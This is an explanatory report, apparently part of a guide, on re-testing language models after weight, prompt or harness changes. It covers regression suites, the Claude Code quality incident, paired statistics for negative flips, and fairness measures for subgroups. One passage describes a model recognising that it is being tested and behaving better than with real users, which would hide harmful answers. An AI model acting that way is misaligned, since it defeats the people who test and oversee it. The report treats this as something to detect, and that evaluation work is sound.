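The known tests are still useful. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen regression suite, a small set of cases covering the product's main uses and past failures. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests that 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are enough to start with. It also suggests that a regression suite should have a pass rate near 100 percent, so that any decline signals a fault. With so few tasks, only large declines will stand out.

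Before running the patched model, the team writes down which tests the release will depend on, how many times it will run each version and how it will count a run that crashes. It also writes down the largest loss it will accept on each measure (the non-inferiority margin). If it sets the margin after seeing a 2-point loss, it can usually find a reason to accept that loss. Under the NSA guidance, accuracy, performance and security should be "within acceptable limits" before a new version goes live, but the organisation chooses the limits.

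### Matching the re-test to the change

The scope of each re-test in this table depends on how many of the model's answers that kind of change can affect. These scopes are a suggested minimum, not an established standard, and a law or contract may require more. The full suite covers accuracy, gaps between subgroups, resistance to attack and over-refusal (refusing or blocking legitimate requests).

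| Change | Minimum re-test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same files moved to identical machines | Short check: compare hashes and run a few dozen fixed prompts | Answers should stay the same, so a difference suggests a faulty set-up |
| Filter rule or threshold | Attacks and legitimate requests that the filter could affect | The filter changes only what it blocks or alters |
| Documents the model consults | Regression suite, plus questions that draw on the new documents | Some answers will change on purpose |
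| Hardware, batch size or number format | Regression suite, several runs, through the production servers | Rounding can alter any answer |
| System prompt, reasoning effort or tools | Full suite on the whole product | The change can affect every request |
| Pruning or quantisation | Full suite on the compressed model | Users get different weights |
| Factual edit, neuron repair, adapter, fine-tuning, unlearning or merging | Full suite, plus attacks devised for the patched model | Nobody can list in advance which answers will change |

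Even a small change to the system prompt can warrant running the full suite. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) divided a set of programming tasks into 52 groups and found that one prompt change made performance worse in 28 of them. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger Opus 4.5 made it worse in only 7 of 52. The prompt experiment used a different model, so the counts don't show that prompt changes are generally riskier than model replacements.

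The table groups all weight patches meant to correct or add behaviour in one row because each can have large side effects that are hard to foresee. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi and Da Silva, 2025) compared old and new versions of models that write Python. Fine-tuning on data from other programming languages increased syntax errors by up to 12 percent, and merging a code model with a general-purpose one reduced correctness by up to 18 percent.

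### Full or selective re-testing

The full suite is expensive to run, especially for agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps. On the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a public set of such tasks, a single entry by Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the rules allow up to eight hours per attempt. The tester has to pay for several runs of two versions of the model. The original fault also stays in the product during testing, which is serious if the chatbot is giving out dangerous recipes.

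Broad scores can also be hard to act on. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes developers at this stage watching a composite score move by a few points without knowing why, and favours narrower tests of whether a particular behaviour still occurs. That is a good reason to include narrow tests, but it doesn't establish which ones are safe to skip.

For ordinary software, code analysis can guarantee that a selection of tests is safe, meaning that it leaves out no test that would have revealed a fault. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* that no such guarantee exists when the change is a new set of learned weights. Testers then have to measure whether a selection is safe by comparing its results with those of full re-tests.

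Their own experiment gives selective testing some support. They simulated a two-armed robot that puts a peg in a hole using four separately trained modules, for reaching, grasping, lifting and placing. When one module changed, their scheme compared the old and new modules' performance on their own, and ran the whole task only if the results were too similar to decide between them. Over 48 updates, it agreed with a reference verdict 81 percent of the time, against 75 percent for re-running the whole task every time, a difference of three decisions, and took half the testing effort. Full re-testing fell short of 100 percent partly because it tolerated a 5-point loss, while the reference counted any loss as a regression. Measuring only how differently the modules behaved took less effort but failed to identify the module that mattered most. It is also unclear how far these results apply to a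 language model, whose weights don't come in separate modules that a tester can run alone.

CASPER is closer to that case. It runs a few tasks from each group on the new version, checks whether the model approaches them differently, and predicts which groups have got worse. In the update from Sonnet to Opus, running one task per group improved the ranking by 14 percent over random order, and running four improved it by 46 percent. But running four tasks from each of the 52 groups means running about 40 percent of the suite. The component that labels the groups found only about two-thirds of those that had got worse. Muse and colleagues suggest that updates within one model family are harder for the method because the behaviour changes less. If so, a small weight patch may be harder still.

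Selective re-testing is easiest to defend when the change can affect only part of the product's behaviour, as with a filter. It is also reasonable during development, when a team has twenty candidate patches and wants to discard the bad ones with less testing, provided the patch it chooses then goes through the full suite. In an emergency, a provider might release a patch to a small share of users after a selective test while the full suite is still running. This depends on being able to restore the baseline quickly, as OpenAI did after a faulty GPT-4o update in 2025. It doesn't work for open-weight models, because the provider can't take back weights that users have downloaded.

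Every selection of tests should include some picked at random from each part of the suite, because the patch's developer has probably already thought about the ones that seem related to the fault.

### The Claude Code case

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes. All three were to the software and instructions around the models, not the weights. As Willison (2026) wrote the next day in a post of the same title, the models themselves were not to blame. The case is still relevant because the testing went wrong in ways that would also hide the side effects of a weight patch.

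On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses were making the program appear frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users disliked the trade-off, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to save money when somebody returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn too, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and the staff's own use of the product. The company fixed it on 10 April.

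On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in most final answers. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, the company ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop, and the company removed the line on 20 April.

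The reduced effort and the deletion bug overlapped for almost two weeks, and the word limit took effect six days after the bug was gone. Each affected different users at different times, so they looked like a vague general decline. At first, Anthropic did not reproduce the complaints in its evaluations or its own use of the product.

Testing one change at a time would have made the causes easier to separate. The word limit went out on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so a before-and-after comparison of the product would have mixed their effects. Anthropic could rule out the new weights as the cause because the drop also appeared when it tested the word limit with the older Opus 4.6. A provider shipping a weight patch and a new prompt together can separate their effects by testing both the old and new weights with both the old and new prompts. This includes testing the new weights with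 the new prompt, because two changes that are harmless separately can cause problems when combined.

The deletion bug shows why the re-test has to cover the whole product. It appeared only when someone resumed an idle session, which a list of separate questions would never reproduce. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the version meant for the public. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version, that it will run a broad test suite for every change to the system prompt, and that it will release riskier changes gradually.

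The word-limit case is the best argument for a wider suite, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how much scores normally vary on the one that showed the drop. Among dozens of evaluations, one or two may well drop by 3 percent by chance. Chance is less likely because the drop appeared in two models, and removing one line of a prompt was easy. But a provider would want to repeat the test before abandoning an expensive weight patch on similar evidence.

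### What makes two versions hard to compare

Test sets change, often for good reasons. Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed 8 tasks and fixed 19, and its maintainers now number their releases according to what testers must do with old results. If the tasks, prompts or computing resources change, testers have to run the models again. If only the grader changes, they can regrade the saved answers, and if only the documentation changes, the old scores stand. A team re-testing a patch can use the same rule for its own suite, except that it should keep tasks that models always solve. The maintainers removed two tasks because every model in the latest generation solved them every time. Such tasks no longer help to rank models, but a regression suite needs them because a failure on one after a patch is a clear warning.

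A faulty grader can produce negative flips that aren't real. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed in a popular coding test, and found serious flaws in 59 percent. To pass one problem, a program had to contain a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the instructions. If the baseline used that name and the patched model used another, the grader would record a regression even if the two programs were equally good. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30 percent of that test's tasks were also broken. It is worth reading a sample of the negative flips by hand before trusting the count.

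A scoring error can affect the original and patched versions by different amounts, so using the same faulty scoring for both doesn't cancel it out. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the organisation's statistical analysis that lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent but had less effect on older ones. If the grader is a language model, the tester also has to freeze the grader's version and prompt.

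Test items can also leak into training data. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the official solution or details of the problem for some tasks. If both the original and patched versions were trained on the test items, the patched model may still reproduce a memorized answer after the patch has damaged the skill being tested, which hides the damage. If the items were only in the patch's training data, the patched model's score will show an improvement that users never see. Searching that data for test items takes little effort and finds exact copies, but it can miss reworded ones, which is another reason to keep freshly written tests in reserve.

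A language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would with a real user. If the patch changes how often this happens, comparing the two versions' test results can be misleading. In an invented example, both versions give harmful answers to 10 percent of dangerous requests when they don't recognise a test, and to none when they do. The baseline recognises 20 percent of the test prompts and the patched model recognises 60 percent. The measured rate of harmful answers falls from 8 to 4 percent, but the rate in real use is unchanged. Testers can check whether either version mentions a test in its reasoning, although a model may recognise one without mentioning it. Prompts modelled on real conversations, with the same system prompt and tools as the product, give both versions fewer clues that they are being tested.

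## Re-testing accuracy: finding the answers that got worse

After both versions have answered the same questions, the tester counts the flips and works out how much of the difference could be due to chance. In an invented example, a provider patches a model that answers customers' questions, then runs both versions once on 2,000 test questions. The baseline gets 1,700 right (85 percent) and the patched model gets 1,720 right (86 percent).

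| | Patched model right | Patched model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline right** | 1,640 | 60 | 1,700 |
| **Baseline wrong** | 80 | 220 | 300 |
| **Total** | 1,720 | 280 | 2,000 |

The net gain of 20 right answers comes from 80 positive flips and 60 negative ones. The negative flip rate is 60 ÷ 2,000, or 3.0 percent, of all items, and 60 ÷ 1,700, or 3.5 percent, of the items the baseline got right. The second figure is closer to what existing users will notice, because about one in 28 of the answers they could rely on is now wrong.

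### Could chance explain the gain?

The usual paired test for right-or-wrong answers is one that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the 1,860 questions on which the two versions got the same mark, since those can't show which version is better. That leaves the 140 flips. If the versions were equally accurate, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, and there would be about 70 of each. McNemar's statistic measures how far the actual split is from even:

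(80 − 60)² ÷ (80 + 60) = 400 ÷ 140 ≈ 2.86

If the two models were equally accurate, a value at least this large would turn up about 9 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.09), so the test does not show an improvement by the common 5 percent standard. An exact calculation from the coin-toss probabilities gives p ≈ 0.11 and is the better choice when there are few flips.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact version of the paired test that checks only for losses. It was designed for compressed models and can detect small changes. On 25,282 test items, storing part of Llama-3.1-8B's working memory less precisely lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, and the probability of such a result by chance was about 1 in 60,000. Another compressed version of the model flipped almost as many marks (8.7 percent of items, against 9.0 percent) but had no detectable loss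 of accuracy. The total number of flips is therefore a poor guide to accuracy unless their direction is also known.

A team has to fix the direction of the test in advance. In the invented example, a one-sided McNemar's test for gains only gives p ≈ 0.045, so a team that chose it after seeing the results could announce a significant improvement.

### How large a loss is still possible?

A p-value doesn't show how much accuracy the patch might have cost. For that, the tester calculates an interval around the difference. If f₊ and f₋ are the shares of positive and negative flips and n is the number of items, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) is

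SE = √{[(f₊ + f₋) − (f₊ − f₋)²] ÷ n} = √{[0.07 − 0.0001] ÷ 2,000} ≈ 0.59 points

The 95 percent interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so here it runs from about −0.2 to +2.2 points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired calculation whenever two models answer the same questions. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, and pairing removes that shared variation without extra testing. If the provider had treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the interval would have been nearly twice as wide, from −1.2 to +3.2 points.

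If the provider had fixed a non-inferiority margin of 1 point before the test, the patched model would have met it, because the whole paired interval lies above −1. With the unpaired interval, it would have missed the margin. The paired interval also includes zero, so the provider can't claim that accuracy improved. The patch still made 60 answers go from right to wrong, and a provider that cares about those needs a separate limit on negative flips.

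Meeting a margin is a stricter requirement than finding no significant loss. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) show in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* that a provider who releases every patch with no significant loss is more likely to release bad ones if the test is small or noisy, because such a test rarely finds anything significant. In one of their simulations, a model had 32 areas of performance with 512 items each, and one area had lost slightly more than the 2 points allowed. The model passed the "no significant loss" rule in 99.7 percent of trials and a non-inferiority test in 2.6 percent.

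The stricter rule can also block good patches. Zhang and his co-authors tried it on small networks that read handwritten digits, with a margin of 3 points and only 35 to 37 test images per digit. It rejected every candidate in all five runs, including those from a second round of training that had raised average accuracy. They used a cautious formula that needs more data than most, but any formula would give imprecise results with so few images.

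The margin should depend on how much loss would matter to users, but the size of the test limits how small a margin it can check. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, fixed a 2-point margin in advance and notes that this was also the smallest margin its paired comparisons could show. If users would object to a 1-point loss, such a test needs more items. Small losses also add up over successive releases. Five patches that each lose 0.9 points all meet a 1-point margin but together lose 4.5 points, so it helps to compare each release with a fixed older version as well as with the previous one.

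### How many items the test needs

The provider in the example was a little lucky. If the patch had made no real difference to accuracy, a test of 2,000 items with the same number of flips would have met the 1-point margin only about 39 percent of the time. For an 80 percent chance, the number of items needed is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × (share of items that flip) ÷ (margin)²

Here 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 95 percent interval and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. The table applies the formula to a patch that leaves accuracy unchanged.

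| Share of items that flip, in either direction | Margin of 0.5 points | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 6,300 | 1,600 | 400 |
| 7 percent | 22,000 | 5,500 | 1,400 |
| 15 percent | 47,000 | 11,800 | 2,900 |

Halving the margin requires four times as many items. The tester can't know before the test what share will flip, so they have to estimate it from earlier patches or a small trial on questions outside the final test.

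These numbers hold only if the questions are independent. Ten questions about one document, or one question in ten languages, give the tester less information than ten unrelated questions. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error, which allows for such groups, was about three times the naive one. If grouping doubled the standard error in the invented example, the interval would run from −1.3 to +3.3 points, and the patch would not meet its margin.

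Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran Llama-3.1-8B ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, with some randomness in its answers. The model was always right or always wrong on 5,604 questions. Removing those made the test about half as long, and it still contained 86 to 89 percent of the flips that two kinds of compression caused. This is sensible for screening many compressed versions of one model. It is riskier for a weight patch, because the patch can break answers that the baseline never got wrong, and testers most need to see those failures.

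### Running the baseline against itself

The patch may not have caused all 60 broken answers. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same unpatched model twice with identical commands and no deliberate randomness, 1.3 percent of the marks changed. Moving it to different hardware or serving software changed up to 2.8 percent. Accuracy stayed within 0.15 points each time because flips in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. At those rates, 2,000 questions would produce 26 to 55 flips with no patch at all, about half of them negative. The provider should run the baseline twice and compare both the second baseline run and the patched model with the first run, then report both results. If the second baseline run has 15 negative flips and the patched model has 60, the patch probably caused most of the 60.

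If the answers users get vary randomly, one answer per question is a poor measure of either version. The tester can ask each question several times, take the share of right answers, and calculate the paired interval from the differences in those shares. Ten answers to one question still count as one item, because they all depend on how hard that question is. In a worked example from Miller, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. Two answers per question then cut the variance of a model's score by a third, and four cut it by half. More repeats cannot cut it by more than two-thirds in this example, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test.

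Repeating each question helps more when the tester compares similar models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many thousands of pairs of language models and found that when scores are paired by question, the randomness of the answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. On a programming test with 164 problems, an unpaired comparison of single answers could typically tell two models apart only if they differed by at least 11 points. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well reduced it to between 2 and 4.

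Miller advises against removing the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, unless users will also get the model at that setting. At zero, a question that the model answers correctly 60 percent of the time becomes one it always gets right, and one at 40 percent becomes one it always gets wrong. The scores then vary less from run to run, but they depend more on which questions are in the test.

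The wording of the questions can matter more than any of this. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen and Qian (2026) tested three services in which a model calls software tools. Re-running the same prompts at temperature zero changed the mark on 0.7 to 2.7 percent of items. Rewording the prompts without changing their meaning produced a spread 11 to 58 times as large. A re-test with one wording per question can miss damage that appears only with a different wording, so the original and patched models should both answer several wordings of the most important questions.

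The random seed used in training affects accuracy as well as refusals. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that repeating one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds moved the scores about twice as much as the usual error bars allowed for. This matters if the provider wants to blame the patch's training data for a loss of accuracy, because the same data with another seed might not have caused it.

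### Many comparisons at once

A re-test usually covers many topics. If the tester checks 20 unrelated topics at the 5 percent level and the patch has changed nothing, there is a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of comparisons, which gives a threshold of 0.0025 for 20 topics. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 questions in the invented example concern refunds, and after the patch 15 of those answers went from right to wrong and one went from wrong to right. The exact paired test gives p ≈ 0.0005, well below the threshold, so the provider should treat this as real damage to one topic even though overall accuracy rose.

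The correction also makes real losses harder to detect. In the simulation by Zhang, Wu and Qian, the bad model passed the "no significant loss" rule in 92.7 percent of trials with one area and 99.7 percent with 32, after the standard correction. A non-inferiority rule that requires every topic to meet its margin doesn't need this correction, because a bad patch has to pass in the topic it damaged. But as the number of topics grows, a good patch becomes more likely to fail in at least one by chance.

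A provider that tests several patches and will release any that passes needs to correct for the number of tests. The same team simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly too harmful. When each was tested at the 5 percent level, at least one passed in 97.5 percent of trials. Dividing the level by 100 reduced this to 3.0 percent. Testing only one chosen patch on the reserved questions avoids the problem.

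To reach a single verdict on several benchmarks, Kübler and colleagues suggest one test that pools all the flips, one on the worst benchmark, and one that combines the separate p-values. Pooling works best when losses are spread across many benchmarks, but it can hide a loss on just one. A version of Llama-3.1-8B with its weights stored in 8 bits showed no significant loss in the pooled test (p = 0.21), while the test on the worst benchmark gave p = 0.014. Reporting a loss whenever any of the three p-values falls below 0.05 can raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15 percent.

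### Negative flips from 2020 to 2024

Researchers began counting negative flips because better models kept making new mistakes. Yan and colleagues, who introduced the measure in a study of image classifiers, found that replacing AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 still caused negative flips on about 3 percent of all images. They also proposed dividing the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. In the invented example, the expected rate is 0.85 × 0.14, or 11.9 percent of the questions, and the actual rate of 3.0 percent is about 25 percent of that. The ratio was about 30 percent for two copies of a network that Yan and colleagues trained separately, so a patch with these numbers has changed the model's mistakes nearly as much as retraining it from scratch would.

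The following year, *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* extended the measure to BERT, a language model then in wide use. On four tasks, fine-tuning again with a different random seed caused negative flips on 2.3 to 4.2 percent of all items. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points but caused negative flips on 2.8 percent of items, eight times the gain in accuracy.

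Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, found the same in larger language models fine-tuned for particular tasks. When they moved from Llama 1 to Llama 2, accuracy on a sentence-completion test rose only from 72.7 to 72.9 percent, but 10.3 percent of all items were negative flips. They argued that a change from one wrong answer to another can matter too, since users learn to work around familiar mistakes. For summaries, they counted any fall in a score for word overlap with a reference summary as a negative flip. By that definition, 49 percent of the summaries got worse, although the average score rose slightly. Two equally good models would produce a figure near 50 percent if any fall counts, so a tester who grades open-ended text should decide beforehand how large a drop counts.

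### Predicting which answers will break

A tester can count negative flips only on questions with known answers, and most questions from users have none. Sheng and Lu therefore looked for signals, available while a model is running, that an answer has probably got worse. Their study covers five updates between models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 and Gemma 1.1 to 2. They treated a sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, separately because the new model was so much stronger. Each model gave one answer per question, at temperature zero.

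The simplest signal is the new model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its chosen option or, for longer answers, to the words it writes. Other signals compare the two versions, such as likelihood drift, which measures how much the probability of a given answer differs between them, and representation drift, which measures how much the model's internal numbers have changed. Sheng and Lu scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen negative flip as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed right. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The ranges in the table cover the five main updates.

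| Benchmark | Items | Negative flip rate, of items the old model got right | Score for the new model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 3,000 | 25–29% | 0.82–0.85 |
| GPQA (multiple-choice science) | 448 | 29–47% | 0.65–0.74 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1,319 | 3–24% | 0.62–0.78 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 5,000 | 5–55% | 0.57–0.68 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 10–25% | 0.42–0.80 |
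| MBPP (programming) | 500 | 10–14% | 0.62–0.79 |

The high flip rates on the multiple-choice tests call for caution. The models had to answer without working through the problem, and the old ones got only 28 to 42 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions right. On GPQA, accuracy was close to the 25 percent that guessing would give. Some of the "broken" answers were probably lucky guesses that the new models didn't repeat.

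Confidence was the best predictor on multiple choice and usually enough on school maths. On harder maths and programming, likelihood drift and a related comparison of the two versions' word probabilities often improved the predictions. On MATH they helped in three of the five updates, and on MBPP likelihood drift helped in four. But the same signals made predictions worse for Mistral on both programming tests, and HumanEval had only 10 to 17 negative flips per update, too few to rank the signals with much certainty. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one. Sheng and Lu hypothesize that confidence works for multiple choice because the answer depends on one decision, whereas a program can fail at any line.

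A signal that measures how much the probabilities of the answer options changed between versions had almost perfect scores on MMLU-Pro, from 0.94 to 1.00. But if the old answer was right, any different answer is wrong, so the signal mostly detects that the answer changed. Sheng and Lu therefore report it separately.

Their results only partly support the linear model's prediction that inputs near the threshold flip first. On MMLU-Pro, the old model's low confidence predicted fairly well which answers would flip (0.74 to 0.84), except in the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3, where more confident answers were more likely to flip. On HumanEval, low confidence predicted flips little better than guessing. Borderline answers are a good place to look for damage in simple classification tasks, but a tester can't rely on them for generated text.

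All of these scores depend on already knowing which of the old answers were right. Without that knowledge, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, because confidence also flags the many questions that both versions get wrong. The score for likelihood drift fell less in some cases, such as from 0.80 to 0.76 on HumanEval for the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5.

Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10 percent of items back to the old model. They report three cases:

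| Update and benchmark | Flips repaired using a comparison of versions | Flips repaired using confidence | Change in accuracy using the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 points |

Random choice would have repaired about 10 percent. Repairs did little to improve accuracy in the first two cases because the old model also got some questions wrong that the new one had learned to answer. The one clear gain, for Gemma, was about three programs out of 164, and the researchers had picked the signal after seeing the results. That signal also requires the old model to write its own answer first, so every request would have to go through both models. With a weight patch, sending a request back to the baseline also exposes it to the original fault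 again.

### Are single-run flips mostly noise?

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, objects to counting flips from one answer per question. An answer can flip by luck, and a question can become much harder for the model without the single answer changing. Cacioli borrowed a remedy from clinical psychology, the Reliable Change Index, which therapists use to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than the imprecision of the questionnaire. For a test question,

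index = (new share of right answers − old share) ÷ standard error of the difference

and a change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Cacioli asked four models 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points, with performance reliably better on 11.0 percent of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3 percent. Performance got worse in physics and better in the other three subjects. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, law was the subject where it got worse. Cacioli also compared the Llama results with single answers at temperature zero. Of the 329 questions where the single answer changed between right and wrong, 25 percent showed no reliable change over ten answers. The single answers missed 42 percent of the 425 questions that had reliably changed.

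Those percentages probably overstate how precise the index is. Cacioli used one standard error for all questions in a pair of models, so a change of two answers in ten counted as "reliable" for Llama. Chance alone often produces a change of that size on a question that a model gets right half the time. With a standard error calculated for such a question, the change would have to exceed four in ten to pass the same test. Cacioli acknowledges the simplification and reports that he found even more reliable changes when he used separate standard errors by difficulty. But when he shuffled the version labels as a check, the Qwen pair had no more deteriorations than shuffling could produce, although the Llama pair did. The comparison with single answers also mixes two settings, because the repeated answers were generated at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the "false" flips may be real changes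 in the model's most probable answer.

Sheng and Lu reply that the index can only measure a regression afterwards, from many answers, whereas they want to predict one from a single answer per model. They add that their flips are reproducible at temperature zero. This justifies their method for prediction, but the flips could still be noise, because Kübler and colleagues also saw marks change at temperature zero. The size of the effect is a better defence, since about 18 percent of all MMLU-Pro marks changed in either direction in the Llama update, compared with the 1.3 to 2.8 percent that Kübler and colleagues saw when the weights stayed the same.

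Re-tests are safer with repeated answers to each question, and Cacioli found that three per question were enough for fairly reliable results. A provider that can't repeat every question can start with the flips. In the invented example, it would ask both versions the 140 flipped questions ten more times, along with a random sample of the 1,860 that didn't flip, since single answers miss some changes. It should judge each question by the new answers only, because the flipped questions were selected using the first answers, and including those would make chance flips look like real ones.

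## Re-testing for bias: comparing groups before and after the patch

A patch can raise a model's overall accuracy while making the model worse for some people. In a hypothetical example, a provider tests a model before and after a patch on the same 10,000 cases, 9,000 about people in group A and 1,000 about people in group B.

| | Cases | Baseline right | Patched model right | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
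| **Group A** | 9,000 | 8,280 (92%) | 8,370 (93%) | +90 |
| **Group B** | 1,000 | 860 (86%) | 810 (81%) | −50 |
| **Everyone** | 10,000 | 9,140 (91.4%) | 9,180 (91.8%) | +40 |

Overall accuracy rises by 0.4 points, but the accuracy gap between the groups doubles from 6 to 12 points, and wrong answers for group B increase from 140 to 190. The overall figure weights each group by its number of cases, so a 1-point gain for group A can offset a loss of up to 9 points for group B.

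Reporting only the gap can also mislead readers, because the gap shrinks when a patch harms only group A and grows when it helps only group A. The results should therefore give each group's change next to the gap.

### Too few cases in the smaller group

Suppose group B's fall came from 80 negative flips and 30 positive ones. Chance would produce a split this uneven only a few times in a million, according to the paired test used for accuracy, and the 95 percent interval for the change is −7.0 to −3.0 points.

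With only 100 cases from group B, the same rates would give 8 negative flips and 3 positive ones. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 23 percent of the time, and the interval runs from −11.4 to +1.4 points. The damage is just as large, but the tester can't tell it from chance. Adding cases from group A would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty about the gap comes from group B.

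The best remedy is to test more cases from group B. If 11 percent of answers flip, as they do here, about 350 cases give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point fall. Checking a non-inferiority margin of 2 points takes about 2,200 cases. The tester can collect as many cases from B as from A, even if B has fewer users, then weight the groups by their share of users when calculating overall accuracy.

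If more cases are hard to find, the tester can pool the flips from several tests that involve the same group. The tests should cover different people, because repeated questions about the same 100 people add little new information. Pooling several small groups into an "other" category is riskier because a loss in one group can cancel a gain in another.

When neither is possible, the tester should publish the interval along with the smallest fall the test would probably have caught, which is about 9 points for 100 cases in this example. It would be true to report only that there was no significant difference, but most readers would take that to mean the patch had not harmed group B.

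### Fairness measures that conflict

Accuracy counts wrongly refused and wrongly granted loans equally, although they harm people in different ways. Other measures count them separately. In another invented example, 1,000 people from each group apply for a loan, which 600 in group A and 400 in group B would repay. The provider patches the model to approve both groups at the same rate, without changing anything for group A.

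| Measure | Meaning | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of all applicants the model approves | 62% | 48% | 62% |
| True positive rate | Share approved among those who would repay | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| False positive rate | Share approved among those who would not repay | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Repayment rate | Share who would repay among those approved | 87% | 75% | 61% |
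| Accuracy | Share of right decisions | 86% | 84% | 74% |

The patch closes the 14-point gap in selection rates. The patched model also meets a common rule of thumb from US employment guidelines, that the lower selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the higher one. The baseline's ratio was 77 percent. But 120 of the 140 extra people in group B who now get a loan can't repay it.

The average absolute odds difference picks this up:

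½ × ( | TPR of A − TPR of B | + | FPR of A − FPR of B | )

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The result goes from 0 to 12.5 points. You et al. used a version based on the model's confidence.

Calibration tests whether a score means the same thing for everyone. A model is calibrated for a group if, for example, about 80 percent of the people it gives an 80 percent chance of repaying do repay. This example has only yes-or-no decisions, so the nearest equivalent is the repayment rate among approved applicants. That rate was already lower for group B than for group A before the patch, and it is lower still afterwards.

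A better patch could not have satisfied every measure either. If r is the share of a group that would repay,

selection rate = TPR × r + FPR × (1 − r)

When both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by (TPR − FPR) × (r of A − r of B), which here is 0.7 × 0.2, or 14 percentage points. The gap disappears only if the groups have the same repayment rate r, or if the model approves good and bad risks equally often and so isn't useful.

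### Choosing the measure before the results

The choice of metric should depend on which mistake hurts people. For a model that screens for a disease, a missed case is usually the worst outcome, so the true positive rate matters most. For a model that freezes bank accounts on suspicion of fraud, the false positive rate matters most. If a doctor or loan officer reads the score and then decides, calibration matters because the same score should justify the same decision.

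The available data can also restrict the choice of metric. Openja, Arcaini and colleagues (2025) point out in *FairFLRep* that selection rates can be compared without knowing the right answers, which makes them useful in areas such as employment and justice, where reliable answers may not exist. They also found that the difference between selection rates and their ratio tended to move together after a repair, as did the gaps in true and false positive rates. A team gains little by tracking both measures in such a pair, except when the favourable outcome is rare. For example, selection rates of 2 percent and 1 percent differ by only one percentage point, but one group is twice as likely to be chosen.

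A team that chooses its bias measure after seeing the results can nearly always find one that improved. Four measures for each of sex, race and age make 12 gaps to compare. If the patch had no real effect on any of them, about half would shrink by chance. In the loan example, a team could choose the selection rate and announce a success, or choose the odds difference and reject the patch. The team should therefore write a plan before the re-test that names one main measure and the reason for choosing it. It should still publish the other measures, so that readers can see any gaps that widened.

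### Repairs that aim at fairness

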